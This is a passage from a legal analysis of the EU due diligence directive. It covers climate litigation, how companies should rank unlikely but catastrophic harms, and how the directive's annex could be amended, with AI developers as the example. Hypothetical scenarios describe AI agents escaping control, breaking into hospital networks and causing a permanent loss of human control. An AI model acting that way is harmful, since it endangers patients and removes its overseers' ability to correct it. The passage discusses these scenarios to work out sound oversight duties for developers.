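The annex does not mention the principles, so they cannot supply a right through the residual clause. A lawyer could cite them only as an opinion on how to read the UN Covenants.

### Climate cases against states

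Courts have mostly considered duties to later generations in cases about climate change. Four decisions are especially relevant.

| Case | Who complained | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Urgenda v. the Netherlands* (Dutch Supreme Court, 2019) | An environmental foundation, on behalf of Dutch residents | The state had to cut emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020 |
| *Neubauer v. Germany* (Federal Constitutional Court, 2021) | Mostly young people, some of them in Bangladesh and Nepal | Germany's climate law was partly unconstitutional because it did not adequately regulate cuts after 2030 |
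| *Billy v. Australia* (UN Human Rights Committee, 2022) | Eight Torres Strait Islanders, also on behalf of six of their children | Australia violated their rights to private and family life and to their culture, but not their right to life |
| *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (European Court of Human Rights, 2024) | An association of older women and four of its members | Switzerland violated the right to private and family life, but the four women's own complaints were inadmissible |

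In *Urgenda*, the Dutch appeal court found that people already alive, especially the young, would face dangerous warming in their lifetimes, so the courts did not need to decide whether unborn people have rights. The Supreme Court held that a risk can be "immediate" even if it will not occur for decades, as long as it directly threatens the people concerned. It also rejected the argument that Dutch emissions were too small to matter, holding that each state must do its part.

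*Neubauer* contains the most developed reasoning about time. The Bundesgerichtshof's *Unterlassungsansprüche gegen einen Automobilhersteller bezogen auf das Inverkehrbringen von Pkw mit Verbrennungsmotor* (2026), a judgment by Germany's highest civil court in a later case against the carmaker BMW, sets out the steps:

- Carbon dioxide warms the earth more or less permanently, so any limit on temperature leaves a limited amount that people can still emit.
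- Whatever the state allows people to emit today reduces what remains for later.
- Almost everything people do causes some emissions, and the constitution obliges the state to halt warming even at the expense of freedom.
- Generous limits today therefore make severe restrictions later legally unavoidable, and this already interferes with people's freedom.

*Neubauer* protects the complainants' own freedom later in their lives, such as a 15-year-old's freedom at 45. The Constitutional Court said that people not yet born do not yet have fundamental rights. The state has a duty to protect them, but the duty is "objective", meaning that no individual has a corresponding right. It would therefore be a mistake to cite the case as recognising the rights of people not yet born.

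Of the four, *Billy* is the most closely connected to the directive, because it interprets the ICCPR, which the directive lists. The islanders feared that the sea would make their islands uninhabitable within 10 to 15 years. A majority of the Committee found no violation of the right to life, because Australia still had time to protect them or, if necessary, relocate them. A company could cite *Billy* to argue that a distant danger does not yet threaten anyone's life. But the Committee was deciding whether Australia had already violated the right, whereas the directive also covers potential impacts.

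In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the Strasbourg court accepted that future generations will probably bear an increasingly severe burden and have no say in today's decisions, but it limited states' legal obligations to people currently alive. It also set a strict test for individuals. As the Bundesgerichtshof summarises it, a person must be exposed to the effects of climate change with great intensity and have an urgent need for individual protection. None of the four women who applied as individuals met this test, but the association did not have to show that its members did, so the court could still rule on Swiss climate policy as a whole.

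In a 2025 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice held that intergenerational equity, or fairness between generations, guides the interpretation of climate treaties but is not a standalone obligation. Opinio Juris' *Not Only Humans, Not Only the Present* (2025) describes the opinion as explicitly recognising the principle. But as Lalonde (2026) notes in *Implications of the ICJ's Advisory Opinion on State Obligations around Climate Change*, the court did not formally recognise future generations as having rights and said only that states should pay "due regard" to their interests. Lalonde's reading carries some weight because he campaigned for the opposite result.

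The Inter-American Court of Human Rights went further and, according to Verfassungsblog (2025), described the climate emergency as an existential threat to the future of humankind. It also found a peremptory norm, a rule that no treaty can override, against human conduct that causes massive and irreversible harm to the balance of the ecosystem. Verfassungsblog (2026) calls this the opinion's most legally audacious step, and I-CONnect's *When Climate Reached the Inter-American Court of Human Rights* reports that the judges disagreed on some of its most ambitious points. However, the court interprets inter-American treaties, none of which is in the directive's annex, and its norm protects the ecosystem, which might survive human extinction.

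### Climate cases against companies

Milieudefensie, the Dutch branch of Friends of the Earth, sued Shell, and in 2021 a Dutch district court ordered the company to cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 45% from 2019 levels by 2030. The Hague Court of Appeal overturned the order on 12 November 2024, as Mussi (2026) reports in *Is the Glass Half Full?*. According to Milieudefensie (2026), the appeal court still found that Shell has a duty to reduce its emissions. But the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright explains that the court considered average global targets too general to apply to a specific company.

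Milieudefensie appealed, and the Dutch Supreme Court heard the case on 22 May 2026. Insurance Journal's *Shell in Top Dutch Court Fight Over Call to Slash Emissions* (2026) reports that Shell wants lawmakers, not courts, to set limits on companies. In *Shell tries to muddy the waters in Climate Case Supreme Court appeal* (2026), Milieudefensie expected the court's advocate general to give an independent opinion by the end of 2026 and the court to rule in the first half of 2027. Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026) says the dates could be slightly later. Milieudefensie filed a second case in April 2026 to stop Shell from drilling new oil and gas fields.

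In a narrower case, Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, sued the German energy company RWE for a share of the cost of protecting his house from a glacial lake that might flood. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm dismissed his claim in 2025 because the danger to his house was too small. Weil's *Climate litigation on the rise* notes that the court still accepted that emitters can in principle be liable for specific risks to property, even in another country, if the claimant proves causation.

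In the BMW case, three directors of a German environmental organisation tried to apply *Neubauer* to a company. They asked the Bundesgerichtshof to stop BMW selling new combustion-engine cars after October 2030 unless it could ensure that the cars added no greenhouse gases to the atmosphere. They argued that BMW was using too much of the remaining carbon budget, which would force the state to impose drastic restrictions on the directors later.

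The court dismissed the claim on 23 March 2026, along with a similar one against Mercedes-Benz. It held that Germany as a whole has a carbon budget but no single company does, so BMW's sales do not make any later restriction legally unavoidable. In the court's view, parliament would be responsible for any future restrictions on people's freedom. Verfassungsblog's *The BMW and Mercedes Climate Cases* (2026) describes the rulings as remarkably restrained. Legislators can also end such litigation altogether. In August 2026, New Zealand ruled out civil liability for contributing to climate change, according to Verfassungsblog's *New Zealand's Shameful Climate Tort Law* (2026).

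### How far the reasoning applies to AI

#### Irreversibility

Extinction and a permanent loss of control are at least as irreversible as global warming, but the steps that lead to them can usually be reversed at first. Each tonne of carbon dioxide does a small amount of lasting damage, whereas a ministry that installs an AI system can usually remove it for some time afterwards. A company therefore has more opportunity to prevent irreversible harm, for instance by making sure that the ministry can still do without the system.

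#### Burdens shifted forward in time

A developer that releases a system before anyone knows how to control it saves money now and leaves other people to regain control later. This resembles the unfairness in *Neubauer*. But the German constitution required the state to halt warming, so the later sacrifices were legally unavoidable. AI risk has no equivalent limit that each new release partly uses up.

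#### Agreed science and measurable budgets

The analogy with climate cases is weakest on scientific evidence. Courts in those cases can rely on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, which the Inter-American Court regards as the most reliable source, according to CEJIL's *The Inter-American Court of Human Rights and the Climate Emergency* (2025). The 25% emissions reduction target in *Urgenda* came from the IPCC's work. The nearest equivalent for AI, the review by Bengio and colleagues, records disagreement about whether a lasting loss of control is possible, and no one can measure how much a particular model adds to that risk.

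The International Court of Justice said that states should not delay preventive action because of uncertainty alone. Lalonde quotes one of its judges, Hilary Charlesworth, who distinguishes prevention, which deals with risk, from precaution, which deals with uncertainty. But precaution does not give a court a specific figure to impose.

The directive requires a company to investigate potential harms and take appropriate measures, whereas Milieudefensie and the claimants against BMW wanted courts to limit what a company could emit or sell. A supervisor doesn't need to know the probability of extinction to check whether a developer has tested its ability to shut down an AI system.

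#### Attribution to one company

AI harms may be easier to attribute than climate harms. The lower court put BMW's share of global emissions at 0.2%, and nobody can trace a particular flood to BMW's cars. If an AI agent escapes its developer's control, the developer's records may show exactly what happened. Easier attribution helps with the active route in Scenario C.

The passive route is more like climate change, but it has no unit of measurement. Lalonde argues that courts should consider states' conduct as a whole, because nobody can link each source of emissions to a specific harm. As in *Cannavacciuolo*, that reasoning suits a state but does not show how much each company must do. The Bundesgerichtshof rejected some of the claims against BMW as too vague for this reason. Even if BMW had stopped selling combustion-engine cars at once, it could not have been certain of meeting the global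 climate targets in those claims. An order to a single developer to "preserve human control" would be too vague for the same reason.

#### State duties and corporate duties

The four cases in the table concern states, which can legislate for everyone in their territory. Under the International Court of Justice's opinion, a state can breach international law by failing to regulate private companies. This gives legislators a good reason to act, but it does not itself create duties for companies.

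The directive partly closes this gap because it is already legislation that imposes duties on companies. A supervisor who asks a developer to look for dangers to life is applying a statute, which weakens Shell's argument about the role of lawmakers. The statute's limits still apply, including the requirement that there be an abuse.

German civil law is also more demanding than the result in the BMW case might suggest. The Bundesgerichtshof confirmed that anyone who creates a danger must take reasonable precautions, sometimes against another person's wrongful act. But if legislators have regulated that danger and the company has complied, a court will not normally demand more unless the facts of the case justify it. EU law set emission limits for BMW's cars, and an AI developer could similarly argue that it had complied with the EU's AI Act. That argument would be more convincing for the ordinary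 sale of a model than for an agent that escaped because of one company's careless supervision.

#### The case for and against

A lawyer applying the climate rulings to AI can point out that courts have required action against dangers that are decades away, affect whole populations and have many causes. Dismissing another irreversible danger because it has the same features would be inconsistent. The case is arguably stronger under the directive, which covers potential impacts and places the duty directly on companies.

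A company would reply that judges could act on climate change because governments had agreed a temperature goal and scientists could translate it into emissions. Without anything similar for AI, a supervisor would have to decide how much risk society should accept, which is a political decision. The company could add that legislators have since deleted Article 22 on climate plans.

The company's argument is convincing against a fixed limit, such as a cap on model size or a ban on releasing models, but much less so against a duty to investigate, which does not depend on knowing how much risk is acceptable. The climate rulings therefore give reasonable support to requiring a developer to look for a distant and irreversible danger to living people, but very little to treating people not yet born as victims in their own right.

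### The narrower definition of stakeholders

A company might argue that Omnibus I excluded harm to future generations when it limited "stakeholders", apart from workers, to people whose rights or interests "are or could be directly affected". The new definition also includes those people's legitimate representatives, but ClientEarth notes that it drops consumers, civil society organisations, and national human rights and environmental institutions.

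Companies need to consult stakeholders only when they identify impacts, draw up action plans and design remedies, and only stakeholders with a link to the stage in question. These limits are meant to reduce burdens on companies, according to Recital 45 of the European Union's amending directive. Its examples of stakeholders are people who live near a polluting plant and indigenous people whose land a business partner uses.

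The narrower definition limits only whom a company must consult, so it doesn't rule out future people as victims. A company can't consult people who don't exist yet, but it can foresee that a system may harm them.

The change does make it less likely that anyone will speak for future generations. A company no longer has to consult an organisation simply because it defends their interests. Such an organisation, or an official ombudsman for future generations, could still claim to be a "legitimate representative" of people who "could be" directly affected, since that wording also covers future effects. But the legislators removed national human rights institutions from the definition, so they probably did not intend to readmit public bodies this way.

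An organisation of young people has a better argument, because its members are alive and could be directly affected later. The Maastricht Principles also treat children and young people as the closest in time to future generations. The members would still have to show a direct effect on themselves, which is difficult if the danger is the same for everyone. Organisations that do not qualify can submit a substantiated concern to the supervisory authority.

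### Scenario C

In the early stage of Scenario C, citizens alive today lose their say over public decisions, and today's children will lose theirs when they reach voting age. If the residual clause covers political participation at all, there is no need to rely on harm to people not yet born, because the harm to people already alive is enough.

*Neubauer* may help against a company that argues it has impaired nobody's rights until a government tries to change the company's system and fails. The German judges accepted that a decision today can already restrict a living person's later freedom. However, they required the restriction to be legally unavoidable, so the comparison works only if the system removes people's options, for instance by preventing any later shutdown. If ministries gradually come to depend on AI, the BMW judgment favours the company, because ministries and parliaments remain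 responsible for their own decisions.

If a developer can foresee a way its own system could cause human extinction, the right to life of people alive today is enough to require the developer to look for that danger, whether or not harm to future generations counts.

Harm to people born later would need separate consideration only if it began after everyone now alive had died. Suppose an AI system worked safely for 120 years and then became impossible to correct. The victims would be persons by then, so the wording of Article 3 could cover them, but a company could hardly foresee the danger so far ahead. None of the climate rulings depended on a harm that would spare everyone now alive.

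## Whether an unlikely but very severe harm must be acted on

A developer may foresee a disaster and still think it very unlikely. Even if one of the three scenarios counts as a potential adverse impact, the directive does not require a company to study every such impact in depth or address them all at once. A company could therefore set aside an unlikely disaster before doing anything about it.

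### From finding an impact to preventing it

The European Union's amended Article 8 and the unamended parts of Articles 9 and 10 set out four steps:

1. **Scoping.** The company looks for general areas of its business where adverse impacts are "most likely to occur and to be most severe".
2. **In-depth assessment.** It studies those areas to obtain reliable information about the impacts, including their causes, severity and likelihood.
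3. **Prioritisation.** If it cannot feasibly address every impact fully and at the same time, it ranks them by severity and likelihood. After addressing the most severe and likely ones within a reasonable time, it must turn to the rest.
4. **Prevention.** It takes appropriate measures to prevent potential impacts or, where it cannot, to mitigate them. Article 3(1)(o) requires these measures to be effective, as well as proportionate and reasonably available.

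Article 3(1)(v) defines severity by an impact's scale, scope or irremediable character, not by its likelihood. The company must consider how grave the harm is, how many people it affects, whether it is irreversible, and whether anyone could restore the victims to their earlier situation within a reasonable time.

The directive does not define likelihood or specify a period over which to measure it. The period matters, because a harm with a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring each year has about a 4% chance of occurring within 40 years. The directive also does not specify whether a company should estimate the likelihood before or after taking its own safeguards into account. Estimating it before is better, because otherwise a company could assume that its safeguards work, conclude that the harm is unlikely, and never check the safeguards.

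### Two readings of "most likely" and "most severe"

The main difficulty is how to read the word "and" in Article 8. On a cumulative reading, an area needs in-depth assessment only if the impacts there are both likely and severe. This excludes most rare disasters at the first step, so the company never compares them with anything else. On a weighing reading, the company considers the two factors together, and very high severity can make up for low likelihood.

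The recitals to Omnibus I give some support to the cumulative reading. Under recital 40, companies need not request information from business partners where they have found "no likely and severe risks". Recital 39 describes scoping as a search for areas where impacts are most likely, without mentioning severity. *Omnibus I*, a summary by the law firm Clifford Chance, also says that after scoping a company must assess only "the most likely and severe adverse impacts", though it does not discuss rare disasters.

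The weighing reading fits the articles better. If "most likely" and "most severe" were two strict tests, a company whose most common harm was minor and whose worst harm was rare would have nothing to assess. The cumulative reading avoids this result if both factors only have to pass some minimum, but the directive doesn't set one. Article 9 also requires companies to rank impacts by severity and likelihood, which would be strange if every unlikely impact had already been excluded. The new Article 8(2a)(c) refers to impacts that are "equally likely to occur or equally severe", which treats the two factors as separate scales.

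The recitals are weaker evidence than they look. Recital 39 omits severity, but Article 8, which prevails over the recital, expressly includes it. The phrase in recital 40 concerns requests to business partners, which Omnibus I was meant to reduce, so it has little bearing on what a company must find out about itself.

Scenario B might need assessment even on the cumulative reading, because companies select areas of the business under Article 8, not individual impacts. The area here would be the use of AI agents inside the developer's own systems. An agent that breaks into outside computers is more likely to expose personal data, which may be an abuse of the right to privacy, than to kill patients. But a company that studies the area because of the privacy risk will examine the same access rights, monitoring and shutdown controls that matter for the risk to patients. A company could try to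 avoid this by defining its areas very narrowly, so a supervisor should check how it defined them.

An impact can also get past the first step through a complaint. Under Article 14(3) of the directive, if a complaint is well founded, the company must treat the impact as one it has identified and take appropriate measures. People can complain if they have reasonable grounds to believe that an adverse impact might affect them, so a hospital patients' association could raise Scenario B even if the company had left it out of its scoping. Anyone with information, including the developer's engineers, can also submit a notification anonymously or in confidence, but a notification does not automatically trigger these duties.

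The Commission could settle much of this in its guidelines, which must cover identification and prioritisation. Human Rights Watch says in *Robust Guidelines for EU Companies Vital to Accountability Law* (2026) that it sent the Commission a submission on the directive on 23 July.

### Severity in the UN and OECD standards

Under Principle 24 of the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a non-binding standard, a company that has to set priorities should start with the impacts that are most severe or that delay would make impossible to remedy. The United Nations' 2012 interpretive guide says that ordinary risk management treats probability as a primary factor alongside severity, but it rejects this approach for human rights. If a potential impact has low probability and high severity, the guide says, "the former does not offset the latter".

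The guide also rules out a simple cost-benefit analysis that weighs the cost of preventing a harm against the cost of being held to account for it. A developer could not justify ignoring a disaster by saying it could afford the fine. However, the principle concerns only the order in which a company acts, and the company remains responsible for its less severe impacts.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, gives likelihood more weight. Its 2026 *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* says that the significance of an impact depends on both likelihood and severity. When an AI system has some risks that are unlikely but very severe and others that are very likely but less severe, the company should consider and monitor both kinds, and have processes ready to respond to whichever it regards as most significant at the time. AusNCP, the Australian contact point for the OECD's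 guidelines on responsible business, similarly says that due diligence should be more extensive when likelihood and severity are both high. A company may do less about an unlikely danger, but neither source allows it to ignore one.

Article 9 of the directive is closer to the OECD's approach, because it lists severity and likelihood without putting either first. A supervisor can cite the UN guide to argue that low probability alone should not exclude a disaster from assessment. The supervisor would find it harder to argue that severity must always take priority, since likelihood would then have almost no role in the ranking.

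### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Each year, an AI developer's systems have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that kills 100,000 people. Accidents at the suppliers that build its data centres kill about five workers a year, and this is nearly certain to continue.

One simple way to compare the two harms is to multiply the probability of each by the number of deaths it would cause. The disaster then accounts for an average of 100 deaths a year (100,000 ÷ 1,000), compared with five among the suppliers' workers. The directive does not prescribe this calculation.

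The results differ by approach:

- On the cumulative reading, with a minimum for each factor, the company assesses the suppliers and passes over the disaster. The accidents are likely, and they are severe because people die.
- On the weighing reading, the disaster comes first by a factor of 20.
- If severity comes first, as in the UN guide, so does the disaster, because it kills 20,000 times as many people as the accidents do in a year.

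In practice, nobody would know the probability of the disaster so exactly. The table shows what happens if the true figure could be 100 times lower or higher.

| Yearly chance of disaster | Average deaths a year | Cumulative reading | Weighing reading | Severity first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | Suppliers only | Suppliers first | Disaster first |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | Suppliers only | Disaster first | Disaster first |
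| 1 in 10 | 10,000 | Probably both, disaster first | Disaster first | Disaster first |

On the weighing reading, the order changes at a chance of 1 in 20,000, where the disaster also accounts for five deaths a year on average. The company therefore only needs to know whether the chance is likely to be above or below that point, not its exact value.

Uncertainty is not in itself a reason to rank the disaster lower. If the company considers the three chances in the table equally plausible, their average is about 3.4%, or roughly 3,400 deaths a year. The middle estimate gives only 100 deaths a year. The average is much higher because the highest estimate accounts for most of it.

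A company could reasonably object that this makes the ranking depend on the estimate with the least evidence, because anyone can imagine a disaster large enough to outweigh every real accident, however small its probability. The objection justifies asking for evidence for the upper estimate, including an account of how the company's systems could cause the deaths, but it does not justify treating an uncertain probability as zero. Scenario C is the hardest case, because researchers disagree about whether a lasting loss of control is possible, and a company could defend a very wide range of figures.

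The ranking also does not determine how much the company should spend on each danger. Suppose a safety programme would halve the deaths at the suppliers, while the only measure available against the disaster would reduce its probability by 1%. On average, the programme would save 2.5 lives a year and the other measure would save one. Measures must be effective to count as appropriate, so the company could not use the larger danger to justify neglecting the suppliers. A company this large can usually afford to work on both, and Article 9 allows it to postpone one only if doing both at once is not feasible.

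### What Omnibus I changed

Omnibus I replaced a duty to "map" operations with the scoping exercise, which is based "solely on reasonably available information". Under Recital 39, this will generally rule out asking business partners for information, and companies have some flexibility in judging what is reasonably available. Clifford Chance describes the information as "already" reasonably available, but the adopted article does not contain that word. The difference could matter for a developer that keeps no records of what its agents do but could easily obtain them, because those records are arguably available to it even though it does not yet have them.

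The change matters more for supply chains than for Scenario B, where the relevant facts are in the developer's own test results and incident reports. Published accounts of other developers' incidents are also easy to obtain. After the events of July 2026, a company would struggle to argue that it had no information about agents attacking outside systems.

Under a new Article 9(4), a company that has ranked its impacts in accordance with Article 9 cannot be penalised for "the mere fact" that it has not addressed a less significant one. This protects a developer that deals with a possible disaster before a minor problem. It should not protect one that ranked the disaster last solely because it was unlikely, since Article 9 requires companies to consider severity too. However, the amendment does not define "less significant", so a company that weighed both likelihood and severity and still put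 the disaster second would have a reasonable defence.

Article 15 now allows five years between reviews, so a developer that completed an assessment in July 2029 might not have another fixed deadline until July 2034. But Omnibus I also added a requirement to review sooner if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the company's measures are "no longer adequate or effective". A significant change still requires an earlier review too, and giving agents a much more capable model, or access to the internet for the first time, would surely qualify. Omnibus I did not change Article 7(3), which also requires companies to review their due diligence policy at least every 24 months.

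### What a supervisor could ask for in Scenario B

Article 5(4) obliges companies to keep evidence of their due diligence for at least five years. In Scenario B, a supervisory authority could ask the developer to show:

- **Its scoping.** Did it treat the internal use of agents as an area of its own, and which incidents and test results did it consider?
- **Its estimates.** How likely is it that an agent will leave its task, reach a hospital's network and disable something that patients need? The developer can estimate the first of these from its own records, even if the other two remain very uncertain.
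- **Its ranking.** What did it put ahead of this danger, and why could it not address both?
- **Its controls.** Has anyone tested the limits on each agent's access, the monitoring and the shutdown procedure?
- **Its reasons for a new review.** Which changes to a model, its tools or its access would lead to another assessment before the five years are over?

The OECD's AI guidance is a useful benchmark for the controls. It recommends trying to make a system fail (red teaming), monitoring its behaviour, and setting up ways to disengage or deactivate it. It also advises companies to consider risks from internal use before they release a system. A response plan should state what would trigger a correction, who makes the decision, which decisions are automatic and whether the plan is binding. If severe harm is occurring or significant harm is imminent, the company should responsibly stop developing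 and deploying the system until it can manage the risk. Although the guidance is voluntary, the OECD links the relevant steps to Articles 8 to 11 of the directive. It cautions that the two sets of expectations are not equivalent.

The patients who might die are too numerous and scattered for the developer to consult them all. Where a company cannot reasonably engage with stakeholders effectively, as here, Article 13(4) requires it to consult experts. The supervisor could ask whether the developer had spoken to hospital security staff about what an intrusion would do and how long a hospital could treat patients without its computers.

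The supervisor could reasonably insist on inexpensive precautions that greatly reduce the danger, such as cutting off internet access for agents that do not need it, even if the developer believed a fatal attack would probably never happen. It could not require every conceivable precaution. It also could not demand proof that the chance of a disaster was below a particular figure, because the directive sets no such limit.

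## Who can change the list, and under what conditions

The current annex probably covers Scenario B, but whether it covers Scenario A and the early stage of Scenario C depends on readings that a court could reject. A government or legislator who wanted more certainty could try to change the list, or at least clarify it, in four ways.

| Route | Who decides | Main condition | Can it create an entry on AI? |
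|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated act | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Every member state has ratified the treaty concerned | No |
| Ordinary legislation | Parliament and the Council, on a proposal from the Commission | A majority in Parliament and a qualified majority in the Council | Yes |
| Guidelines | The Commission | They stay within the directive's wording | No |
| National law | A single member state | The limits in Article 4 | Perhaps, for the companies that the state regulates |

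### Delegated acts

Article 3(2), in the European Union's consolidated text, gives the Commission the power to amend the annex by delegated act for three purposes:

- It may add a reference to a treaty article, if every member state has ratified the treaty and the article falls within a right, prohibition or obligation already in the annex.
- It may update a reference after states have amended, replaced or repealed a treaty.
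- It may replace the listed human rights and labour instruments or add new ones, following developments in the relevant international bodies. A new instrument must cover the same subject matter as the listed ones, and every member state must have ratified it.

All three concern references to treaties, so the Commission cannot use this power to add a new right to Section 1, or even a new example to an existing entry. For instance, it could not add a company's failure to control an AI agent to entry 1, which already mentions the failure to control security guards.

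Before adopting a delegated act, the Commission must consult experts chosen by the member states. Parliament and the Council then have two months to object, and either can extend this to four. An objection from either one stops the act. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts.

#### Why the power is so narrow

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows delegated acts to change only the "non-essential elements" of a law and reserves the essential elements for legislation. In a 2012 judgment about border surveillance at sea, the Court of Justice held that a rule is essential if it requires political choices that belong to the legislature, such as how to weigh conflicting interests.

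A new entry on AI catastrophe would almost certainly require such choices, because it would determine which dangers a company must look for and could be fined for ignoring. The requirement that every member state has ratified a treaty partly addresses this concern, since each government has then already accepted the treaty's content. But accepting a duty for the state differs from imposing one on companies, so the Commission would be wise to use even its express powers cautiously.

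#### What a delegated act could do for AI

Adding Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights to entry 1 would probably be the most useful step. Every member state has ratified the Convention, and Article 2 plainly concerns the right to life. Supervisors would then have to interpret the entry in line with Article 2, which would make it much harder to disregard the Strasbourg court's judgments on dangerous activities and uncertain science.

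A company could object that the Convention is not among the listed instruments, and that Article 3(1)(c)(i) protects the 16 rights only as they appear in those instruments. This objection is not very strong, because if the Commission could refer only to listed instruments, it would have little reason to check whether every member state had ratified them. The drafters chose those instruments because every member state had already done so.

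This change would help with the meaning of "abuse" in Scenarios A and B, but it would not bring customers' use into the chain of activities or help with the early stage of Scenario C. Every member state has ratified the ICCPR, but the Commission could not add political participation (Article 25) to the 16 rights because it does not fall within any of them.

Adding an instrument to Section 2 would have a wider effect, because the residual clause would then cover the rights in that instrument too. The Covenants cover so much of human rights law that the "same subject matter" test may exclude few human rights treaties. The ratification test is likely to be harder to meet, and it would also apply to the Council of Europe's AI convention.

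### The precedent of the ILO safety conventions

The list can be slow to change. The directive's annex omits two ILO conventions on health and safety at work. Convention 155, from 1981, requires a national policy on the subject, and Convention 187, from 2006, promotes continuous improvement. In June 2022 the ILO declared both fundamental, with European countries voting in favour, according to Agence Europe's *16 Member States not complying with latest ILO conventions*.

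The omission was deliberate. Under recital 32 in the Council of the EU's text, the Commission is expected to add both instruments by delegated act "once ratified by all Member States". The Council's compromise text from early 2024 already had almost the same wording.

Neither convention has met the condition yet. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention Concerning Occupational Safety and Health and the Working Environment* shows that 20 of the 27 member states had ratified Convention 155 by May 2026, all but Austria, Estonia, Germany, Lithuania, Malta, Poland and Romania. The database's *Convention concerning the promotional framework for occupational safety and health* shows that 18 had ratified Convention 187 by August 2026, all but Croatia, Estonia, Hungary, Ireland, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, Poland and Romania.

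In 2022, seven member states had ratified neither convention and nine had ratified only one. By mid-2026, those numbers had fallen to five and six. France was among the latest, ratifying Convention 155 on 16 February 2026 (EUROGIP, *FRANCE*, 2026), about 45 years after its adoption. Member states completed seven of the 23 missing ratifications in about four years. At that rate, the other 16 would take roughly nine more years, and possibly longer, because the last few governments may well be the most reluctant.

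In its assessment of the draft directive, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2024) warned that many member states had put off ratification with the excuse that they already had to comply with more detailed EU law on safety at work. Governments could use the same excuse for not ratifying an AI treaty, because they already have the AI Act.

Recital 32 suggests that treaties older than the directive could be added to Section 2. The Commission may add only "new" instruments there, but the recital treats conventions from 1981 and 2006 as suitable candidates, so "new" seems to mean new to the list. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the Commission could instead add articles of the two conventions to entry 6, on working conditions, where a treaty does not have to be new.

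### Ordinary legislation

Parliament and the Council can make any addition to the annex that is compatible with the EU treaties. They can also make changes that a delegated act could not, such as giving an example of abuse that involves AI or bringing customers' use of a model into the chain of activities.

Parliament and the Council adopted Omnibus I under the ordinary legislative procedure, and a law adding an AI entry would presumably follow the same one. Under that procedure, the Council normally decides by qualified majority, which requires at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. A single government therefore cannot block a new law that adds a treaty to the list, although it can block a delegated act adding the same treaty for decades by not ratifying it. The Council's insistence in 2022 on treaties that every member state had ratified was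 a political choice, and the legislators could make a different one.

The Commission has to propose the law first. Parliament can ask it for a proposal, but the Commission may refuse if it gives reasons.

#### The review due in 2031

Article 36(2)(d) requires the Commission to assess whether the annex needs to be modified, "including in light of international developments", and whether it should cover additional adverse impacts, in particular those on good governance. Covering adverse impacts on good governance might help with Scenario C. Omnibus I changed other parts of Article 36 but not this point.

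Article 36(2)(c) also requires the Commission to consider whether to revise the definition of "chain of activities", which is the main obstacle in Scenario A. Under point (b), as amended in 2026, the Commission must consider a special approach for high-risk sectors, and whether to cover companies with more than EUR 450 million in turnover and, if they are EU companies, more than 1,000 employees. Changes under point (b) could bring a European AI developer with high revenue and few staff within the directive.

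The Commission's first report is due by 26 July 2031, a year later than originally planned, and further reports will follow every five years instead of every three. Only the first report has to address the annex, so if the Commission decides in 2031 that it is too early to say anything about AI, Article 36 does not oblige it to return to the question in 2036.

The Commission may well decide that, because companies will have had their duties for only two years by then and it will have little experience to draw on. Omnibus I also deleted a separate review, due in July 2026, of whether financial companies needed additional duties. According to Recital 50, the deadline left too little time to learn from the general rules.

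Even a favourable report would take years to have an effect. The original directive took nearly 28 months from proposal to adoption. Omnibus I took about a year after the Commission announced its simplification agenda in February 2025, and it gave member states another 29 months to change their laws. If a proposal accompanied the 2031 report and followed one of these timetables, the new duty would probably start to apply to companies between late 2034 and 2036.

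The Commission does not have to wait for the review, however, and the legislators can act fast when they agree. In April 2025, about two months after that announcement, they adopted a short directive that only postponed deadlines.

### Commission guidelines

Article 19 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on how companies should carry out due diligence. Guidelines on the process, risk factors and sources of information are due by 26 July 2027, and those on sharing information and how stakeholders can take part are due by 26 July 2028. Article 19 also requires guidance for specific sectors but sets no deadline for it. That guidance would be the natural place for a chapter on AI.

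The Commission was still gathering views in the summer of 2026, when Human Rights Watch sent in its submission. The Business and Human Rights Centre, which tracks companies' conduct, published a notice whose title, *BHR practitioners, lawyers and academics call on EU to avoid further delays*, shows that specialists were already worried about the timetable. Omnibus I had moved the first deadline for the guidelines from January to July 2027. Under recital 46, companies should have two years between the guidelines and the start of their duties, so each further delay would reduce their time to prepare.

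Guidelines can clarify the directive but cannot add to the list. The Commission could advise AI developers to treat the internal use of agents as a separate area when they look for adverse impacts, and not to dismiss a possible disaster merely because it is unlikely. It could also explain that design and release decisions are part of a company's own operations. It could not tell developers to treat the loss of human control as an adverse impact in itself, because the annex would first have to protect a right against it.

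The guidelines are meant to help companies meet their obligations "in a practical manner", so a long discussion of what "abuse" means might go beyond their purpose. Risk factors are a safer basis for guidance, because Article 19(2)(d) expressly covers risks connected with products, services and sectors. The Commission could describe an agent's internet access, or the information about pathogens that a model contains, as such risk factors.

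Courts do not have to follow the guidelines, though supervisors probably would in most cases. The Commission must review the guidelines periodically, so it could respond to a new type of incident much sooner than the legislators could amend the annex.

### National law

#### What member states may no longer change

Article 4(1) prevents member states from adopting human rights and environmental due diligence obligations that diverge from certain articles of the directive. In 2024, it covered only the basic duties to identify, prevent and end adverse impacts. Omnibus I extended it to most of the due diligence process, including the rules on group companies, ranking impacts, complaints, monitoring and reporting.

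Under Article 4(2), member states may adopt stricter rules on matters that Article 4(1) does not mention. They may also adopt rules that are "more specific in terms of the objective or the field covered", including rules on specific products, services or situations.

According to Recital 38, the legislators wanted to preserve national freedom to deal with "emerging specific risks", a phrase that fits frontier AI well. But the recital also excludes national laws that regulate due diligence in general or "in an entire sector". This appears to conflict with an earlier sentence in the recital, which allows national rules on "specific sectors of activity". The two can be reconciled if a member state may regulate a particular danger within a sector but may not replace the directive's whole due diligence process for every company in it.

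#### A national law on frontier models

Applied to AI, this distinction gives different results for different laws.

| National rule | Compatible with Article 4? |
|---|---|
| Every AI company must carry out due diligence on all human rights, under national procedures | No, because it regulates an entire sector |
| Developers of frontier models must look for and prevent mass-casualty misuse and loss of control | Probably, because it concerns a specific product and specific harms |
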